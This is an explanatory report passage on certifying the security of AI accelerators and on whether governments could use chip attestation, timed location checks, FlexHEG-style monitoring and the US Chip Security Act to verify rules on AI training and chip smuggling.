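A full Common Criteria evaluation costs too much for many cheap connected devices. GlobalPlatform's SESIP method lowers the cost by reusing results. A chipmaker can have its secure boot evaluated once, and a doorbell manufacturer that buys the chip then pays only to evaluate what it adds. SESIP's levels range from self-assessment to testing with the kind of attacks that laboratories use on bank-card chips.

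PSA Certified is a similar scheme that Arm founded with other companies. At its lowest level, a laboratory reviews the manufacturer's answers to a questionnaire. Higher levels add testing against software attacks, and then against physical ones.

GlobalPlatform took over PSA Certified in 2025 to put it under open, industry-led governance. Arm's role in the scheme had been awkward because Arm designs the processors in many of the chips that the scheme certifies. GlobalPlatform also wants to align the scheme with SESIP, so that manufacturers can prepare more simply and cheaply for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products. Most of the act applies from late 2027. Neither PSA Certified nor SESIP was designed for GPUs that must protect data from the data centre's owner.

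### What laboratories have tested on AI accelerators

The H100 has a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. The certificate is number 5446, at level 2 out of 4, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA get it.

The process took more than 29 months, during which NVIDIA brought out Blackwell and started on Rubin. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024. In atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, certificate 5445 dates from 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 from 5 August, so the H100's certificate must date from about the same week.

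FIPS 140 testing is closer to conformance testing than to an attack. The laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms correctly and manages its keys properly. At level 2, physical tampering must also leave visible signs. The laboratory does not have to test whether the GPU's firewall keeps the operator out of GPU memory or whether its attestation reports are true. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* says that the validated module may be only one part of the product a customer buys.

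Few other accelerators seem to be heading for validation. On 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of modules under test had 226 entries, and none of those displayed was identifiably a data-centre GPU or TPU. Google had five entries, including encryption engines, and AMD had its Versal chip, some versions of which include an AI accelerator. An NVIDIA module called Vera PSC has reached the next stage, government review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Its name suggests that it belongs to the Vera processor in NVIDIA's newest racks, not to the GPUs.

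NVIDIA has also taken a different product through Common Criteria. TrustCB's *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* covers software for cars.

So the public evidence about the H100's isolation comes mainly from NVIDIA and from outside researchers such as Gu and colleagues. These researchers could not explain the values they read from some of the chip's control registers. An evaluation laboratory with access to NVIDIA's confidential documents could find out what those registers do.

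The Open Compute Project's firmware review programme, S.A.F.E., gives reviewers that kind of access. The maker of a data-centre device pays an approved security firm to examine the device's firmware, normally including the source code. The firm publishes a short signed report that includes the hash of the version it reviewed and lists any serious problems that remain. A verifier can compare this hash with the device's attested measurement to check that the device is running the reviewed firmware.

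However, the programme does not cover flaws in the silicon or attacks with probes. Each report applies to only one firmware version, so every update needs another review. Customers see the summary but not the code.

### ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has tried to cover the whole AI server in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). The document applies to data centres and to smaller "edge" sites near users, and takes its threat analysis unchanged from an earlier ETSI report.

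The services it describes suggest what those threats are. The platform should protect models and datasets in storage, in transit and in use, and separate customers who share an accelerator. It should also recover interrupted training, protect logs, and detect attempts to copy a model or extract sensitive data through its answers.

Three of its mechanisms are close to the subjects of earlier chapters:

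- **Confidential computing.** The host and the accelerator each have a root of trust, a unique key and a hardware-protected environment. A management module configures both environments, and the connection between them may use encryption, isolation or both.
- **Accelerator isolation.** Each customer gets a fixed share of the accelerator's computing power and memory. ETSI prefers hardware isolation but also allows software.
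- **Model bill of materials.** This is a record of how somebody trained a model. The developer sends the information to the platform, which protects it with its own key and returns a proof. The proof shows that nobody has changed the record since, but not that it was true to begin with. ETSI leaves the format for later work.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A laboratory could test some of them as written, but not others.

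| What the platform has to do | Strength | Could a laboratory test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disable external ports such as debugging ports after manufacture | Shall | Yes, by trying to use them |
| Prohibit remote access to accounts with full privileges | Shall | Yes, by trying to log in |
| Use secure boot | Shall | Yes, by installing altered firmware |
| Process models and data in a secure, isolated environment | Shall | Only partly, because ETSI sets no level of attack to resist |
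| Restore interrupted training to the moment of the fault | Shall | Yes, but a system that returns to its last checkpoint might fail |
| Check a model's integrity before using it | Should | Yes, by changing one weight |
| Protect the connection between processor and accelerator | Should | Partly, because ETSI does not say how strong the protection must be |
| Make it difficult for customers to detect each other | Should | No, because "difficult" has no measure |
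| Use "advanced" anomaly detection | Should | No, for the same reason |

The provisions that matter most to a model's owner are mostly recommendations, so a platform could meet every mandatory requirement (marked "shall") and still send weights to the GPU unencrypted or run a model without checking it. The rules that keep one customer out of another's share of an accelerator do use "shall", but they appear in passages labelled as examples, which are not normally binding.

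ETSI describes the connections between the specification's components as "not testable" and treats them as advisory. The specification does not reference SPDM, TDISP or the RATS architecture, so two platforms could both follow it and still produce evidence that no single verifier can interpret. It is useful as a checklist for designers and buyers, but a laboratory would need a test method and a defined attacker before it could certify a product against it.

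### Is a protection profile for accelerators worth the cost?

A protection profile would supply both. It could require a laboratory to attack the GPU's memory firewall, its encrypted links, its attestation key and the way it erases one customer's data before serving the next. Buyers could then compare how well NVIDIA, AMD and Google products resist the same attacker, which they cannot do from the companies' own descriptions.

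There is some demand for this. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and methods for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments.

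The main objection is the time an evaluation takes. If it took as long as the H100's FIPS certification, it would finish after many customers had moved to a newer chip. Firmware changes even faster, and a certificate covers only particular versions, so a manufacturer might delay a security patch to keep its certificate, which would leave customers worse off.

These problems are good reasons not to evaluate every new GPU from scratch, but they apply less to the parts that change slowly. The root of trust and the attestation code could stay much the same for several generations, especially if manufacturers use a shared design such as Caliptra. DSC iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile* (2020) already covers dedicated security components, including roots of trust, and could be a starting point. For each new chip, a laboratory would then examine only the new isolation hardware and how the parts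 fit together, and firmware reviews could cover updates between chips.

The profile would also have to specify which attackers a product must resist. If it excluded physical attacks, as the processor vendors do, an accelerator could pass without being tested against an operator with a probe. If it included physical attacks, current servers might fail because of their processors' memory, however secure the GPU was. The profile should therefore have at least two levels, one for customers who trust the data centre's staff and one for those who don't.

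GlobalPlatform is a plausible author because it has a TEE evaluation method and an accredited certification body. In 2026 it launched Pavona, a collection of open-source security designs for chips, including those in AI data centres. The AI chipmaker Tenstorrent is a founding member. Google belongs to GlobalPlatform, but the 2026 membership list does not include NVIDIA, AMD or Intel. Without their cooperation, a laboratory would lack the design documents it needs and most of the chips that customers rent.

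## Could governments use these standards to verify rules on AI?

In April 2020, 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed ways for AI developers to back up what they say about their systems (Brundage, Avin et al., *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*). They argued that published ethics principles were not enough, because outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company followed them. They wanted regulators, users and rival developers to be able to check.

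Two of their ten recommendations concerned hardware that could provide evidence. They asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators, or at least to agree on how to use existing secure processors for machine learning. They also asked at least one AI lab to measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project.

Vendors have largely built the security features. NVIDIA's GPUs can now isolate a customer's work and attest to their firmware, and researchers have prototypes that sign a model's test results. But vendors designed these features for customers who distrust a cloud operator, whereas a government may distrust the developer that owns the machines. Methods for measuring computing use have progressed less. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own reports of how much computing they used, with no independent technical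 way to check them.

### Five things a government might check

| Question | What attestation supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | A signed identity | Timed replies to servers in known places |
| Who controls it? | The chip's identity and a measurement of the software | A register of owners, and identity checks on people who rent |
| How much computation did a training run use? | A measurement of the program that reports the total | Counters that the operator cannot alter, and rules for adding up chips |
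| Which model did the run produce? | Hashes of the data, checkpoints and final weights | Proof that this training produced these weights |
| Did a required evaluation take place? | A signed score tied to the weights' hash | An official test, and a rule that the developer serves only the tested model |

A GPU's certificate identifies the chip, not who owns or rents it. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPUs would still pass every location check. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), new US rules on remote access already cover Malaysia and Singapore.

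To enforce such rules, a government would need to track each chip in a register from factory to disposal and have cloud providers verify their customers. Providers would also have to compare records, because a customer can split a large job among several of them. Attestation could help if the provider certified a customer's public key and the virtual machine included that key in its evidence, but it wouldn't reveal that the customer was a shell company.

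**Computation.** The basic sum is simple:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 GPUs that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is plausible for an H100. The cluster reaches the threshold in about 29 days. If the developer leaves half the GPUs out of its report, the run appears to have used only half the threshold amount.

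A measured training program could count its own operations and put the total in its signed evidence. The regulator could then trust that total, but would learn nothing about programs running on other chips. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power, but NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging. Software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator.

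Large training runs also leave cruder signs. Software that analyses power, network and processor use has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work. Electricity consumption alone can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training AI or running something else, such as a climate simulation.

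A threshold would have loopholes even if the count were perfect. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let a model do more computation when it answers.

Signed checkpoint records can stop a developer from rewriting the history of a training run, but they do not show that the training between two checkpoints happened. A proof of training would address this. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training and checks that it leads to the next saved weights.

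Repeating everything would take as much computing power as the original run, so the inspector has to check a sample instead. The developer also has to reveal data and weights to somebody. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow at this scale, so one proposal Ansari describes is to use a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Property attestation, which ties an evaluation result to a hash of the model's weights, is closer to being usable because Schnabl and colleagues have built a prototype. What it still needs is mostly rules. A regulator would have to choose the test, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed, and require evidence from the servers that answer the public's questions.

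### How a chip can prove where it is

Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock. The GPU returns a signed reply. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the message has gone out and back in that time, so

distance ≤ ct / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Each millisecond therefore corresponds to 150 kilometres.

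Suppose a company has permission to use a GPU in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the reply after 10 milliseconds. The GPU is then at most 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the GPU can't be on Hainan or on the mainland beyond it. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the GPU could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it could be in southern China, or in Singapore on a slow network.

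The check needs a signature because any computer in Singapore could otherwise answer in the GPU's place. It also needs timing, because the GPU could sign from anywhere. If a computer in Singapore forwards the nonce to a GPU in China and waits for the signature, the extra distance shows up as delay.

Someone cheating can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. The verifier draws a circle around each of several landmarks, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

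In practice, the measured time includes the GPU's processing time, which makes the distance limit less precise. In Duddu and colleagues' experiments, Intel hardware took about 30 milliseconds to sign. A GPU that slow could prove only that it was within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, however close it actually was. The GPU could instead reply at once with a short code calculated from a secret it already shared with the landmark, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

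Light also travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre than through a vacuum. A verifier could assume fibre speed and draw smaller circles, but an operator with a straight radio link could then respond in time from outside them. Basing the circles on *c* makes them larger but rules this out, because no signal travels faster.

Software for this would be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take several dozen landmarks and less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

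### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced a tool now called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA described it as an optional service that data centres install themselves to monitor their GPUs' use, settings and errors. The program that runs on the customer's side is open source. The service can also estimate which country a GPU is in. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, says this feature uses the GPU's confidential computing functions together with the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers.

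NVIDIA says the program also sends each GPU's signed measurements to the company's verification service. The location estimate is harder to fake if the GPU itself answers the timed message. If the program on the server answers instead, an operator could fake the location by running a copy of that program in an approved country.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). For comparison, 100,000 GPUs would fill fewer than four sites of the 27,500-GPU size that NVIDIA is helping to plan. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also carry out physical checks.

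NVIDIA's position on smuggling had changed by then. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters of advanced AI chips guard against smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later recalled NVIDIA's technical staff telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that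 the staff put nothing in writing. NVIDIA's own tool now makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for a rough location.

The act may not require location signals. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose just one of several kinds, including timed location checks and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and an owner who knows the date could also borrow GPUs for the day.

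The act then became part of the negotiations over the annual US defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the bill. On 9 December the bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week. The final wording may differ from the March version.

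### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Location is the easiest of the five questions because the chip only has to answer a message. To check how somebody uses a chip, the hardware has to watch the work. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues proposed a design for this called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Ansari describes its main parts:

- A **guarantee processor** sits beside the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. It counts operations, encrypts the chip's traffic and signs records of what the chip did.
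- A **tamper-resistant enclosure** surrounds both. If somebody breaks in, it erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.
- An **operating licence** expires unless an authority renews it. All or most of a chosen group of governments might have to approve the renewal.

With such records, a developer could also show that it did *not* do something, which ordinary attestation cannot show. Suppose a cluster can perform 100 units of computation in a month, and signed records show that 97 went to approved work. At most three units remain for anything secret, so a forbidden kind of training that needs 20 units cannot have taken place on that cluster. The developer could still have done it on another cluster that nobody knows about.

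Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. They thought strong physical security could take several years. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down. The slowdown could be large, because fast accelerators depend on moving enormous amounts of data.

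Petrie's alternative design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block stops working when its allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of those in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure protects them. FlexHEG's single processor is easier to protect physically, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole scheme. Ansari suggests adapting today's counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and using the enclosed design for international agreements.

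### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some have more than one rating, depending on how secure the implementation is.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, customer identity checks, location checks in software |
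| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting, proof of training, FlexHEG, attestation that governments could rely on |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Joint approval of training runs by several parties, limits on networking built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore among the least mature. The survey estimates that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

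The ratings come from published papers, and Ansari used the more cautious view where those papers disagreed, so the ratings can be out of date. For example, NVIDIA had already announced Fleet Intelligence when the survey rated location software as "near-term". The ratings for on-chip counting and FlexHEG seem less likely to be out of date, because both mechanisms depend on new silicon.

The survey also warns that governments have limited time to act. In 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced chip manufacturing, so a handful of governments could require a new feature in most of the world's supply. According to Ansari, this opportunity is already narrowing and may last only about as long as the least mature mechanisms take to develop and spread.

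### Why the checks might fail

The party under inspection usually has the hardware and could tamper with it. An operator who extracted a GPU's signing key could put the key in a small computer in Singapore and use the GPU in China. The computer would answer location checks quickly and with a valid signature. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel servers by attaching cheap equipment to the memory, although they did not extract a GPU's key. More simply, smugglers could keep the chip offline. It then could not prove where it is, but neither could a chip in a legitimate data centre with no internet connection.

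Ansari replies that the hardware only has to make tampering evident, not prevent it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections do for nuclear material. An inspector can detect cheating without any cryptography by finding an empty slot where a GPU supposedly sent a recent reply. This works well against companies, which would have to attack every chip separately and keep their staff quiet, but less well against a government that can refuse inspectors entry and spend years looking for one flaw that all the chips share.

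Chips already on the market are another problem. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The March version of the Chip Security Act applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it apparently would not cover a chip that stays with its current owner abroad.

Supporters can point out that a rule on new chips gradually covers most of the world's computing power, because old chips wear out and fall behind. But better algorithms let developers do more with old chips, and better distributed training methods let them use chips in many places at once. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Registers and inspections are the best available way to cover older hardware, because neither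 needs a new feature in the chip.

Remote checks could also give vendors or governments too much power. People have long worried that the TPM would make a machine serve someone other than its owner, and remote checks raise the same worry on a larger scale. NVIDIA told Wccftech that its location service has no kill switch, and a location check doesn't need one, since the chip only has to sign a message. But Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Whoever issues the licences could then stop the GPUs by refusing to renew their licences.

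FlexHEG would divide that power among several governments. If renewal needs every government's approval, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by doing nothing. If it needs a majority, a coalition can shut down the chips of a country it outvotes. A safer arrangement would have the chips report violations and governments impose the penalties, but enforcement would be slower.

### What the United States and China would both need

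A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe evidence signed with a key that an American company controls, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about evidence from a Chinese accelerator. Current US policy makes trust harder to establish. Washington wants location checks to keep chips out of China, and Beijing denounced the move to put the measures in the defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China is unlikely to accept the same system, run by the same company, as neutral.

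Petrie and colleagues recommend an open design such as Caliptra for the guarantee processor, so that both countries can look for hidden weaknesses. They would also have to check that the factories had followed it. Inspectors could choose finished chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the design. If one chip in 100 had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

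1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent. If only one in 1,000 had been altered, they would need to destroy about 3,000 chips for the same confidence, and they would also have to recognise the alteration when they saw it.

Each country could instead add its own security processor to every accelerator, and a record would be valid under the treaty only if both processors had signed it. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to forge a record. Both processors would still depend on data from the accelerator, so they would need to observe its traffic directly instead of relying on the totals it reports.

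The existing standards could supply much of the format. SPDM and TPM 2.0 already allow both Chinese and Western cryptographic algorithms, and the RATS architecture lets each country run its own verifier on the same evidence. The two governments would have to agree on the reference values and on a narrow set of things to disclose. For example, a record might show that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model's design or data. They would also need a procedure for failed checks, because some healthy GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 will fail them. That procedure should prevent either side from treating a faulty network card as a treaty violation.

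None of this would reveal a data centre that one side had never declared. Inspectors would have to look for it by other means, such as chip sales records, electricity use and infrared images of waste heat. They would also need the right to visit whatever they found.
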